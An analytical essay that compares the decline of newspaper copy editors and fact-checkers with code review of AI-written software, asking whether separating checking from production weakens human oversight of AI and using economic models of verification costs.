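# What happens to AI oversight when checking is separated from production work

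## Making, checking and the argument from fact-checking

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people checking whether an AI system's output is correct and does what they wanted, and correcting or stopping the system when the output falls short. Until recently, how fast people could write roughly limited how much there was to check. For software, that limit has mostly gone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and somebody still has to find out whether that code works.

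American magazines and newspapers long employed people to catch mistakes before publication, but from the 1990s many publishers cut those jobs. By analogy, one might argue that once checking AI's work becomes a separate job, employers will cut it and oversight will weaken. Stated this loosely, the argument conflates three changes that can each happen without the others: fewer people holding checking jobs, less output being checked, and the checks themselves getting worse.

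Production means making something, such as an article, code or an experiment. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether finished or proposed work is correct and does what people wanted. A reporter who writes a story about the city budget is producing, and the copy editor who compares the story's figures with the budget document is verifying. In a software team, one developer writes the code that lets customers pay by bank transfer, and a tester then tries a transfer from an empty account to see what happens.

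Checking capacity is how much work the available people can check to a given standard in a given time. If four copy editors can each read eight stories properly in an evening, their capacity is 32 stories an evening. The definition has to include a standard because anyone can approve any number of stories without reading them.

### Two senses of unbundling

Unbundling means separating checking from making, most obviously by giving the checking to a distinct post, such as a copy editor, a tester or an auditor. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Editors*, copy editors correct language and style and may also verify sources, facts, dates and statistics, though in smaller organisations one editor may do all the editorial work. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes testers as planning and running tests and reporting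 defects. The United States had about 187,600 tester jobs and 1.7 million developer jobs in 2025, or roughly one tester job for every nine developer jobs. That ratio understates the amount of checking, since developers also review each other's code.

A separate checker looks at a story afresh. But the job is also a line in the budget, so a manager can cut it far more easily than they can end a reporter's habit of rereading her own notes.

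AI separates making from checking in a different way, without any formal reorganisation. A developer asks a model for some code, reads what comes back and accepts it. She is still responsible for the code, but she lacks the understanding that comes from writing it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Naur (1985) gave the classic account of what people learn by making something. He argued that the main product of programming was the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with its part of the world, and that documentation could not fully convey this understanding to anyone else. In one of his examples, a second group set out to extend a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They had the annotated program text, written design discussions and personal advice from the original group. In several major cases they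 still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The original group spotted the problems at once.

Storey (2026) applies this point to AI in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*. A developer who writes code, even messy code, has to build a partial mental model of it, but can accept generated code without one. Storey calls the loss of shared understanding that builds up across a team "cognitive debt", and notes that human code review helps to repair it because review spreads understanding as well as catching defects.

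Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how making code affects a person's ability to find errors in it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code unaided, made another with a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), and only read the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted four errors in each of the participant's own solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written, 80% in code they had made with the LLM and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the time taken to find one error was about 33, 42 and 87 seconds respectively.

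So people who had prompted for code were closer to its authors than to strangers. But the tasks were tiny, and the LLM was a small one that failed one of the three tasks on every first attempt, which kept people involved. A developer who gives an AI agent a day's work and reads only the result is probably closer to a stranger. The experimenters also added the errors after the participants had finished, so authors could find many of them by remembering the original, and they attributed 59.3% of their finds in self-written code to memory. The experiment therefore tests understanding. It does not test whether people can see their own mistakes, and blindness to those mistakes is a large part of the case for a separate checker.

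### Headcount, coverage, depth and escaped errors

Headcount is the number of people who hold checking jobs. Coverage is the share of output that gets any check, and it needs separate figures for people and automated tools, because a tool can scan every change while people read hardly any. Depth is how closely a checker examines an item, which researchers have to infer from signs such as written comments or errors found. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches users or readers.

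Suppose a company has four reviewers, who each have 25 hours a week for checking. Its developers make 200 changes a week, and one in ten contains an error. A 30-minute check finds 60% of errors. After the company adopts AI tools, the number of changes triples, the error rate stays the same, and management hires two more reviewers. The six reviewers can either keep spending 30 minutes per change and leave some unread, or check every change for 15 minutes and find only 35% of errors.

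| Per week | Before AI tools | After, half-hour checks | After, every change checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Changes | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Human coverage | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes per check | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| Errors escaped | 8 | 42 | 39 |

Headcount went up by half and the reviewers caught more errors than before, but about five times as many errors escaped. Reviewing every change barely helped, because the reviewers had to check each one less thoroughly. The AI tools' error rate matters just as much. If the tools made an error in one change in fifty, the company could leave half its changes unread and let through about as many errors as it did at the start.

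### Pull requests and scalable oversight

Much of the evidence about checking in software comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that an author submits for review before anyone merges them into the main version of the code. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, reviewers can comment on specific lines and then either leave general feedback, approve the change or request further changes. Administrators can require an approval before a merge. A silent approval is one given without any written comment. Its record looks the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully for an hour or didn't read it at all.

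The record can also miss checks that did happen. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of AI-generated pull requests, warns that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) adds that counts of reviews and comments may not reflect how thorough a review was. More checks may go unrecorded as habits change. AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), but at least one new tool lets developers review changes inside their conversations with an agent, without opening a pull request.

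AI researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods of supervising AI with limited human effort, or on work that people find hard to judge. Bodkin and colleagues quote an early definition of each kind. Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making good use of scarce human oversight in training, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. One family of methods splits a hard task into parts that people can check, though *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks that are hard to judge. The evaluator, or judge, is the person whose judgement a method relies on.

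*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses first on the scarcity of human time. In its central case, people could understand any single action of an AI given enough time, but the AI takes too many actions for them to spend that long on each. The limit is therefore the oversight budget per action, the human time available to check each one. In the invented company, that budget is 150 hours for 600 changes, or 15 minutes each. A reviewer could understand a security flaw that takes three hours to find, but finding it would far exceed the budget. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Newsroom history is relevant to this shortage of hours, but it offers much less guidance on work that no human could judge.

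### Fact-checking before and after publication

"Fact-checking" has several meanings, and a count that mixes them will mislead. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) distinguishes between a specialist's job of confirming details before publication, the verification every reporter does, and public reports on claims already in circulation. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first checking departments in the 1920s. Daily newspapers typically had no such department and relied on copy editors, who also had other duties. Outlets such as PolitiFact, which rates politicians' statements, do the third kind of fact-checking.

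In-house and public fact-checking have moved in opposite directions. Beaudreau's *Historical Shifts and Present Tensions* describes magazines cutting their fact-checkers in the years before political fact-checking sites became common. Reporters' Lab (2026), which tracks public fact-checking projects, found that their number grew steadily until 2022, then almost stopped growing, and fell by 23 in 2025. A newspaper that closed its copy desk and started a column on politicians' claims could have more fact-checkers while checking less of its own reporting. The analogy with AI is to in-house checking, which an organisation does on its own work before release.

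### The argument, premise by premise

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, set out much of the reasoning as an economic model. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result does not fall with it, because human time limits it. As the gap widens, firms find it rational to release unverified work, since they keep the gains while others share the risk. Using AI to check AI creates false confidence where the two have the same blind spots, and cutting junior jobs shrinks the supply of future experts who could check. A model of this kind can show how the outcome might come about. Whether it has ever come about is a question for history, which is where newsrooms come in:

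1. Separate checking roles in newsrooms shrank. Stable staff numbers would count against this, as would signs that the same people carried on under other job titles. If reporters' jobs shrank just as fast, the premise would survive, but it would no longer show that checkers are especially easy to cut.
2. The causes of that decline also operate where AI makes production cheap. This fails if publishers cut checkers mainly because their income collapsed, and AI users face no such collapse. Firms that spend more on checking as production gets cheaper would be evidence against it too.
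3. Code review, security review and documentation are similar enough to newsroom checking to follow the same path. Human coverage and depth that held steady while AI output grew would tell against this. So would safeguards that newsrooms lacked, if they kept human checking in place under pressure.
4. AI checkers do not fully replace the people lost. The contrary evidence would be AI checkers that let no more errors escape than the people did, at realistic volumes. The tests would have to include correlated errors, the mistakes that maker and checker tend to share, so that the check misses them.
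5. AI oversight depends on such people. Oversight methods that worked equally well with unskilled evaluators, or with hardly any, would undermine this. So would evidence that AI developers find and train their evaluators without drawing on the people who now do checking jobs.
6. So oversight of AI weakens.

The conclusion depends on some of these premises more than others. If the newsroom analogy failed, AI could still produce more than people can check, but someone would have to show this with direct evidence from software. If AI checkers did fully replace the people lost, the conclusion would fail however badly newsrooms had fared. The opening premise is also about jobs, while the conclusion is about how well people oversee AI. Fewer jobs weaken oversight only if coverage or depth falls, and in the invented company oversight got worse even as the number of reviewers rose.

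## What happened to newspaper copy editors and fact-checkers

The newsroom argument starts from the claim that separate checking jobs declined. American daily newspapers are a good place to test this because the American Society of News Editors surveyed newsrooms every year and sorted the staff by job. For its *2012 census* (2012), 985 of the country's 1,386 dailies responded, and the society estimated the rest from papers of similar circulation.

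### Copy editors against reporters

Beaujon (2013), who covered the media for the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, wrote that the census had found 10,676 copy editors in 2002 and 5,675 in 2012, a fall of almost 47%. Over the same decade, reporting jobs fell by 26% and supervisors' jobs by 24%, both a little over half the rate for copy editors.

But the society changed its job categories between 2002 and 2012. The American Press Institute's *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?* counts copy editors and layout editors together in 2002 and adds online producers in 2007. Its companion tables, *How were journalists of color represented across different newsroom roles?*, list copy editors separately from producers and designers from 2012. The two groups totaled 8,866 people that year, so the 5,675 is almost certainly copy editors alone. The combined category shrank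 by only 17% from 2002 to 2012. Over the same period, reporters fell from 24,492 to 18,091 and total newsroom staff from 54,414 to 40,566, so on this reading the checkers lost a smaller share of their jobs than their colleagues did.

The 17% is no more trustworthy than the 47%. Between 2011 and 2012 the category grew by 870 people, while newsrooms as a whole lost about 1,000 and the count of photographers and artists dropped by 720. Most likely, some designers whom papers had listed as artists moved into the new group. Comparing only years in which the definition stayed the same avoids the problem:

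| Census years | Copy editors' category | Reporters | All newsroom staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | −2% | −1% | −2% |
| 2007–2011 | −28% | −24% | −24% |
| 2012–2015 | −21% | −16% | −19% |

Each time, the copy editors' category shrank faster than reporting, by about five percentage points in the two periods of heavy cuts. This changed the ratio only slightly, from 2.2 reporters for each person in the category in 2007 to 2.3 in 2011. If every reporter had kept writing the same amount, each copy editor's load would have grown by about 6%.

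Checking jobs fell by more than a quarter in four years, mostly because newsrooms shrank. The table gives only modest support to the idea that checkers are especially easy to cut. It may somewhat understate the effect, since a paper that replaced a copy editor with a web producer would show no change. A former executive editor of The Seattle Times told Poynter (2014) that his paper and many others had tried hard to protect front-line reporting and editing, and that copy editing and layout took a bigger share of the cuts.

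The census can also overstate the loss of copy editors. Guskin (2013), in *Newspaper newsrooms suffer large staffing decreases*, explained that many newspaper chains moved copy editing to regional centres that served several papers, and each paper could decide whether to count its share of those staff. A copy editor could therefore drop out of the count while still editing the same paper's stories from another city. Guskin also listed large papers that sent in no figures for the 2013 release, including USA Today and the Los Angeles Times. The Pew Research Center notes that the years given are years of publication, so the figures describe staffing slightly earlier than their labels suggest.

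*The Changing Newsroom*, a 2008 Pew Research Center survey of editors, found that 42% of newspapers had reduced the number of copy editors in the previous three years, while 12% had added some. At larger papers the figures were 67% and 2%. The next most common cuts were to photographers (31% of papers) and general editors (30%). Because the survey counted papers, one that lost a single copy editor out of twelve counts the same as one that closed its copy desk. Papers were also hiring for the web. 57% had put more resources into web-only editing, and some of those new editors presumably checked stories too.

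### Closed desks and shared desks

The New York Times used to send each story first to a "backfielder", an editor who assigned it and worked on it with the reporter, and then to copy editors, who checked facts and sources, cleared up confusion and wrote the headline. In 2017 management decided to replace the separate copy desk with a single layer of editors who would do both jobs. It invited more than 100 copy editors to apply for about 50 posts, the Bangor Daily News reported, and hundreds of employees walked out in protest. Bernoff reprinted a staff letter in *To the New York Times* that put the number of copy editors at 109. The paper's two top editors replied that they were ending the free-standing desk but not copy editing, and that most of the copy editors would find other editing jobs there.

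If the two editors were right, the Times lost far fewer editors overall than copy editors. But it gave up having each story read by someone who had taken no part in producing it. Merrill Perlman, who once ran the paper's copy desks, made this objection to Vento in *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, saying that everyone who works on a story now has a stake in it. In 2019 the Times restored a little of the old arrangement with a "flex" desk for style and standards.

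The Dallas Morning News went further. Hearst, the American media company that bought the paper in September 2025, had reportedly told staff by 19 November that it would close both the main copy desk and the one for sports, and have an outside company produce the printed pages. *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US* (Tobitt, 2026) put the loss at 26 jobs. Hearst also planned 18 new newsroom jobs, according to *Dallas Morning News Lay-Offs Impact 26 Staffers* (2025), a post on the media blog Media Confidential. If Hearst filled them all, the newsroom would shrink by only eight people but would still have no copy desk.

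The paper's union said the plan broke a contract that capped job losses from outsourcing at 20 over three years. The US labour regulator, the NLRB, lists a charge from the day of the announcement as open (*Dallas News Corporation (Hearst)*, 2025). Hearst went ahead and laid off the entire desk, according to *What's next for the Post-Gazette?* by the NewsGuild, the union's national body.

Some newsrooms have kept or hired copy editors. The Texas Tribune laid off its whole copy desk in August 2023, but the Los Angeles Times still had a traditional one when Vento wrote. The Baltimore Banner, a local news organisation built from scratch, hired three copy editors and engaged McIntyre (2025), a veteran of the trade, as a freelancer. McIntyre is not a neutral source, and he admits that almost nobody else does this any more. But the Banner had no old desk to preserve, and its founders chose to pay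 for copy editors when they could have done without them.

A newspaper chain can close a copy desk and still have its stories checked elsewhere. In 2012 the Canadian chain Postmedia dismissed most of the two dozen copy editors at its Ottawa newswire, and it later shut the office. Much of the copy editing for its papers moved to a centre in Hamilton, Ontario, that served nine of them. Lypny, in *Copy editors laid off more than other newsroom staffers*, quotes the chief executive as saying that copy editors at every outlet had been going over the same non-local stories. That reasoning holds for an article that nine papers share, because one careful reading can replace nine and fewer editors can check the same stories. It is weaker for local news, because a distant editor is less likely to notice a wrong street name. Lypny asks who was left to edit local stories before they went to Hamilton.

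The share of stories that were copy edited seems to have fallen more online than in print. Lypny cites a 2009 study in which fewer than half of US newspapers always copy edited their online stories. Of the publications that skipped copy editing, just under 60% said it would delay posting. Editors were also short of time for each story. A retired copy editor at the Canadian Press news agency recalled seven-hour night shifts in which as few as three people handled 120 to 150 stories. With three people, that leaves between eight and eleven minutes per story, hardly enough to read it, correct it and call somebody about a doubtful figure.

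### Magazine checkers

None of these numbers is a count of dedicated fact-checkers. The census covered daily newspapers and had no category for them, so copy editors serve as a reasonable but loose proxy. The Columbia Journalism Review called copy editors the original "fact check", and those at the Times listed checking facts and reviewing sources among their routine duties, but copy editors have to fit this checking around work on grammar, headlines and length.

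Beaudreau's history describes magazines cutting fact-checkers too, but without a count like the newspaper census, we can't tell how many jobs were lost or how fast. The New Yorker still employs fact-checkers. At other magazines, checking is part of a broader job, so a count of fact-checkers would miss the people who do it. In Notes from Below's *At the periphery of journalism*, a former magazine sub-editor (the British term for a copy editor) describes a team of two who checked data and names. They also corrected grammar, trimmed articles, wrote headlines and found pictures, usually in the day or two before the first pages went to the printer.

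### Did more errors get through?

Fewer checkers should mean more published mistakes, and many copy editors are sure that it did, but there is little measured evidence of the effect. Lypny describes a 2011 experiment in which people read articles with errors more slowly than error-free versions, remembered less of them and found them less credible. Research for the American Copy Editors Society in the same year found that frequent news readers could tell edited stories from unedited ones and preferred the edited ones. Fred Vultee, a journalism professor at Wayne State University, told Vento that readers care little about breaches of the style guide and much more about poor organisation and obvious questions left unanswered.

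All of this concerns what editing is worth to a reader, but it doesn't show whether newspapers printed more errors after they cut their copy desks. Finding out would require counting errors in the same papers before and after a cut, and preferably in similar papers that kept their desks, because much else changed in those years. The Pew survey found that papers were losing their most experienced reporters and editors to buyouts while reporters worked faster and filed to more outlets, so a rise in errors could have come from the reporting or from the cuts to copy editing.

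Accounts from inside newsrooms are mixed. One editor of a large metropolitan paper told Pew's researchers that he saw more holes in his paper's stories and more stories that were poorly sourced. But Pew reported that far fewer than half of the editors interviewed said they could see such problems. Their answers are still evidence, although they had approved many of the cuts and had reason not to look too hard.

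Published corrections are an unreliable measure of how many errors a newspaper prints, because a correction appears only when somebody notices the mistake and the paper admits it. A newsroom with fewer editors could therefore print more errors and correct fewer of them. Even professional fact-checkers have no common practice for corrections. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026), in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, summarise a study of accredited European fact-checking organisations in which correction habits depended more on each organisation's culture than on shared norms.

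### Public fact-checking and platform money

Public fact-checking of politicians' statements and viral posts grew while copy desks shrank. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2023) counted 11 public fact-checking sites worldwide in 2008 and 424 in 2022. Social media companies, most importantly Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid for much of the later growth. Stremlau and colleagues date the rapid expansion to the years when these companies began funding the work. But the Duke Reporters' Lab (2022) counted 186 sites in 2016, so the field was already growing before most of that money arrived.

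In early 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Duke lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reported that only 10 new fact-checking projects started that year and more than 30 stopped publishing. One of those, Logically Facts in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Other losses had little to do with platforms. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its author took a buyout. The worldwide count of projects fell from 464 in 2024 to 441 at the end of 2025 and 437 on 1 June 2026.

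That is only 6% below the peak, and Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, notes that many Meta-funded programmes outside the United States were still running. But the number of projects is a poor measure of how much checking they do, since an organisation that shrinks from ten people to four still counts as one project. When their international network surveyed more than 100 fact-checking organisations, over a third had cut staff in 2025 and three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, reports that the number of articles they published was already down by about 6% in mid-2025.

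More cuts may follow. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for its professional fact-checking programme there. Users write notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. Meta's oversight board objected that the notes were not a sufficient replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. The volunteers would therefore have replaced little of that site's checking, though their notes may well reach posts that no professional looked at.

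The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) wanted both systems. They thought notes could add coverage for simple or low-stakes claims, but found them slow to appear and weak on contentious claims. Fact-checkers have an obvious interest in that answer, though other research cited in the paper also found that notes often arrive too late to affect posts while they are spreading fastest.

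Platforms that moved away from professional fact-checkers gave reasons such as the difficulty of checking at scale, alleged political bias and declining public trust. Newspapers cut copy editors because they were running out of money. Because the causes differ, Meta's move away from fact-checkers is weak evidence about in-house checking.

### Lost revenue or cheap production

The newspaper precedent has a serious weakness as evidence about AI. In the years the census covers, checkers lost their jobs mainly because newspapers lost income, not because stories became cheaper to produce. The Bangor Daily News reported that employment at American newspapers fell from 412,000 in 2001 to 174,000 in 2016, after a massive decline in print advertising. Lypny cites an estimate that publishers gained one dollar online for every seven they lost in print advertising. According to Poynter (2013), the biggest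 drop in newsroom jobs, 13,500, came in the recession years of 2007 to 2009. MediaPost's *Newsroom Headcounts Fall Again* found that over a decade newsroom staff declined in almost exactly the same proportion as newspapers' whole workforce, which includes advertising sales and delivery workers.

The dates don't fit either, because the census figures by job stop in 2015 and the Times closed its desk in 2017, years before publishers could buy AI tools that wrote articles on almost any subject. Publishers did have software for routine pieces, such as the automated company earnings reports that the Associated Press began running in 2014. The history supports the narrower claim that publishers in financial trouble cut checkers slightly faster than reporters. A software company whose sales are rising while AI writes its code is in a different position, and could spend some of what it saves on more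 checking.

Parts of this history resemble the AI case. The web removed the limits that printed pages and nightly deadlines had put on how much a newspaper could publish. Papers published more, and many let online stories go out unedited because editing would slow them down. Faster publishing therefore contributed directly to editors checking a smaller share of stories. The Times also doesn't fit well into an account of collapse, since its copy editors pointed out in 2017 that readers were subscribing in record numbers. Management still spoke of limited resources, and said it wanted to invest more in recruiting top talent for the biggest stories.

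The closest case to a direct test is McClatchy, a chain of 30 American newspapers, which in 2026 introduced an AI tool that mostly turns its reporters' articles into summaries. In September it announced deep layoffs. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, counted at least 90 unionised journalists and media workers among those affected. McClatchy told the union in Idaho that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages.

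This looks like the pattern the argument predicts, with text getting cheaper and people leaving, but the details fit less well. At the Idaho Statesman, McClatchy laid off 10 of 18 reporters and three of four editors. Editors lost a larger share, although the comparison means little with only four people, and most of those laid off were reporters, who produce the news. Money was also still a factor. In November, executives told staff that the local journalism the company had long relied on was no longer a viable business model, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. A company that can meet its payroll may still cut staff because it expects its income to shrink.

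Some human checking of the AI text continued at McClatchy. Reporters at The Sacramento Bee found out about the tool because an editor asked one of them to review a summary of their own story. When unionised reporters refused to have their names on such pieces, many newsrooms used editors' names instead and disclosed that AI had helped produce the pieces. A name on an article doesn't show how closely anyone read it. A technical analysis that Mills Rodrigo cites found that AI-generated content made up as much as 20% of the articles on the websites of The Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star.

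AI text has already reached print without a proper check. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement whose reading list recommended nonexistent books attributed to real authors. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and had not checked it. The paper had bought the finished pages from an outside supplier and trusted the supplier to have checked them, and its own newsroom had not reviewed them. No one had removed a checker from the supplement's production because of AI.

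A similar failure happened online in December 2026 at the Washington Sun, which prohibits using AI to write or edit stories. The newspaper found a number of recent articles on its website that broke this rule, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*. It removed some and rewrote parts of others after they had been published.

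## Why organisations cut or keep separate checkers

A software company with healthy sales hasn't lost income as the newspapers did, so if it cuts its checkers, it must have another reason. That reason probably has to do with how much a check is worth to the company paying for it.

### When a check pays for itself

A producer gains from checking an item when:

probability of an error × detection rate × loss the producer bears > cost of the check

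The detection rate is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, so the left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The rule leaves out false alarms and the cost of fixing what the check finds, which makes checking look slightly better than it is.

Suppose a company produces 100 items, 5% of which contain an error. Checking an item costs $20 and finds 60% of errors, and each missed error costs the company $1,000. A check saves $30 on average (0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000), which is more than it costs, so the company checks every item. It catches three errors and misses two.

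AI then raises output to 500 items and cuts the error rate to 2%. A check still costs $20 but now saves the company only $12 on average, so the company stops checking and all ten errors escape. This makes sense for the company, because checking everything would cost $10,000 and prevent only $6,000 of its losses. But if each escaped error also costs customers and other outsiders $2,000, the total loss per error is $3,000 and an average check prevents $36 of harm. Society would then be better off if the company kept checking.

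| | Before AI | With AI, company's losses | With AI, everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss per escaped error | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Average saving per check | $30 | $12 | $36 |
| Cost per check | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Errors escaped | 2 | 10 | 4 |

The company stops checking because AI makes fewer mistakes, and the extra volume has no effect on that decision. If the error rate had stayed at 5%, each check would still save $30, so the company would check all 500 items, and ten errors would escape anyway. A customer who buys a single item is no worse off than before, since 2% of items reach customers with an error in both cases. But the total number of errors in circulation has grown, which matters a lot for problems such as security flaws in software, where an attacker needs to find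 only one.

Some items are also riskier than the average. Suppose 100 of the 500 items are risky and contain eight of the ten errors. Checking one of those saves $48, so the company would keep checking them and catch about half of all its errors for $2,000. A company that knows where its errors tend to be can cut most of its checking and keep the most useful checks.

AI may not lower the error rate. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of producing a scientific paper used to act as a rough filter, because a plausible one took time and expertise. AI weakens this filter without making papers comparably easier to check, and everyone who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, began accepting survey articles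 only if they had already passed peer review. arXiv responded to easier production by requiring more checking, but left that work to journals and conferences.

### Cheap automation and costly verification

Catalini and colleagues apply a similar comparison to the whole economy. They number all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Automating task *i* costs *i*/*K*, where *K* combines computing power and recorded knowledge. Firms automate a task once this cost falls below the human wage *w*, so AI does a share *wK* of all tasks. Doubling *K* doubles that share, up to 100%.

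Verifying a task costs *w* × *t*/*S*, where *S* is the checker's experience and *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. That time is milliseconds for some coding errors and years for an investment in a start-up. A firm can afford to verify a task if this cost is below *B*, the most it is willing to pay.

Making the cost proportional to *t* is a strong assumption. A reviewer might spend half an hour on a change whose flaw would surface two years later, and most employers would count only the half hour. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. This may suit a partner in an investment firm, but it fits a salaried code reviewer much less well. It also makes errors that surface slowly look more expensive to check for than they often are.

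The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The two cut-offs, *w* and *B*, also divide tasks into four zones. As an invented example, suppose people can afford to verify 60% of tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard, while AI improves from doing 50% of tasks to doing 90%:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Share of tasks before | Share of tasks after |
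|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30% | 54% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 36% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 6% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20% | 4% |

The gap rises from minus 10 to plus 30 percentage points. Even when it is negative, a fifth of all tasks are cheap for AI to do but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks, not the gap, drive the risk.

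Catalini and colleagues use "verifiable share" in two ways. Work that is both automated and verifiable rises from 30% to 54% of all tasks, but stays at 60% of the work AI does. So better AI alone doesn't reduce the share of its work that is verifiable. That share falls only if the tasks automated later are harder to verify than the earlier ones, or if people get worse at verifying. Catalini and colleagues expect people to get worse as junior jobs disappear.

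Firms still have a reason to deploy AI in the runaway risk zone, because they save the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI whether or not anyone verifies the result. If failures cost the firm less than verification would, releasing unverified work is the profitable choice, as it was for the company with the $12 saving. Catalini and colleagues calculate the firm's expected liability by multiplying the price it pays for failures, how far the AI departs from what people want, the unverified share of its work, and the volume of that work. The firm chooses its verification budget to minimise this liability plus the cost of verifying, so if the price of failure is close to zero, it verifies as little as it can.

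Catalini and colleagues derive four propositions. First, as *K* grows, AI's share of tasks approaches 100%, while human experience limits what people can verify. Second, people have less experience when they practise less. Third, if oversight stays constant, alignment settles at a level that is lower when the gap is wider. Fourth, people can verify more with larger budgets, more training or better monitoring tools.

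The proofs are sound, but the conclusions depend largely on the assumptions. In the model, AI ends up doing everything because the formula lets the cost of automation fall towards zero. The propositions take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of *K* as given. Catalini and colleagues also assume that automation crowds out human practice, and that AI checkers make errors correlated with those of the AI they check. The claim that matters most for newsrooms and software firms is that competing firms will verify too little, but it comes from an extension that they only sketch.

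Another extension conflicts with the main model, in which more experienced checkers make verification cheaper. In the extension, experience makes verification more expensive because experts' wages rise faster than their speed. Both can happen, but not for the same task at the same time. The forecast that losing expertise will raise the cost of verification depends on experience making verification cheaper.

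### Paying per item or paying once

The sketched extension also implies that the firm's best verification budget rises with the volume of AI work, whereas volume made no difference in the simple rule.

The reason is that under the simple rule the firm pays for each check, while in Catalini and colleagues' model it pays for a level of verification that covers all its output. Suppose the firm could buy a $5,000 set of automated tests that catches 60% of errors. Before AI, the tests would catch three errors and save $3,000, so they wouldn't be worth buying. With AI, they would catch six and save $6,000. The change that made it unprofitable to pay people to read each item therefore makes the tests worth buying. Somebody has to write and maintain those tests, so some checking jobs may survive in that form, though probably not for the same people.

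Firms can also use one human check to cover more AI work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who has AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, then checks only the report. Adding another AI step requires no extra check, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each step works 95% of the time, three steps in a row work about 86% of the time, with one check instead of three. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, just to avoid a check in the middle of the chain.

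A person still checks every finished report, so coverage looks complete, but somebody reading a polished report is unlikely to notice that the AI pulled the wrong customers' records two steps earlier. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the report takes the same effort however many AI steps came before it. That may be true, but the reviewer would then catch a smaller share of errors for the same effort. Their data on American occupations and business processes show that AI use clusters in neighbouring steps. This supports the idea that AI steps form chains, but the data don't show whether checking has declined, because they record who carries out each step and not how often people check the results.

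### The case for more checkers

There is a good economic argument that cheaper production should create more and better-paid checking jobs. When two things are useful only together and one gets cheaper, people want more of the other.

Suppose a software feature takes eight hours to write and two to check, at $50 an hour, so it costs $500. AI cuts the writing to one hour and the cost to $150. If customers then buy three times as many features, the company needs three times as many hours of checking, even though its total hours fall slightly. Because skilled reviewers take years to train, their pay should also rise.

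Gans and Goldfarb (2026) give a second reason in *O-Ring Automation*. They build on the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, in which a product needs several essential tasks and one done badly spoils the rest. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, workers can concentrate on the others and do them better. Automation also makes the remaining tasks more valuable, so workers' income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that the usual measures of how exposed jobs are to AI overstate how many workers it will displace.

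In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when that would be good for workers. One condition is that the remaining work is a bottleneck for quality, and another is that lower prices or better service bring in enough new customers. Otherwise the job gets smaller and fewer people do it.

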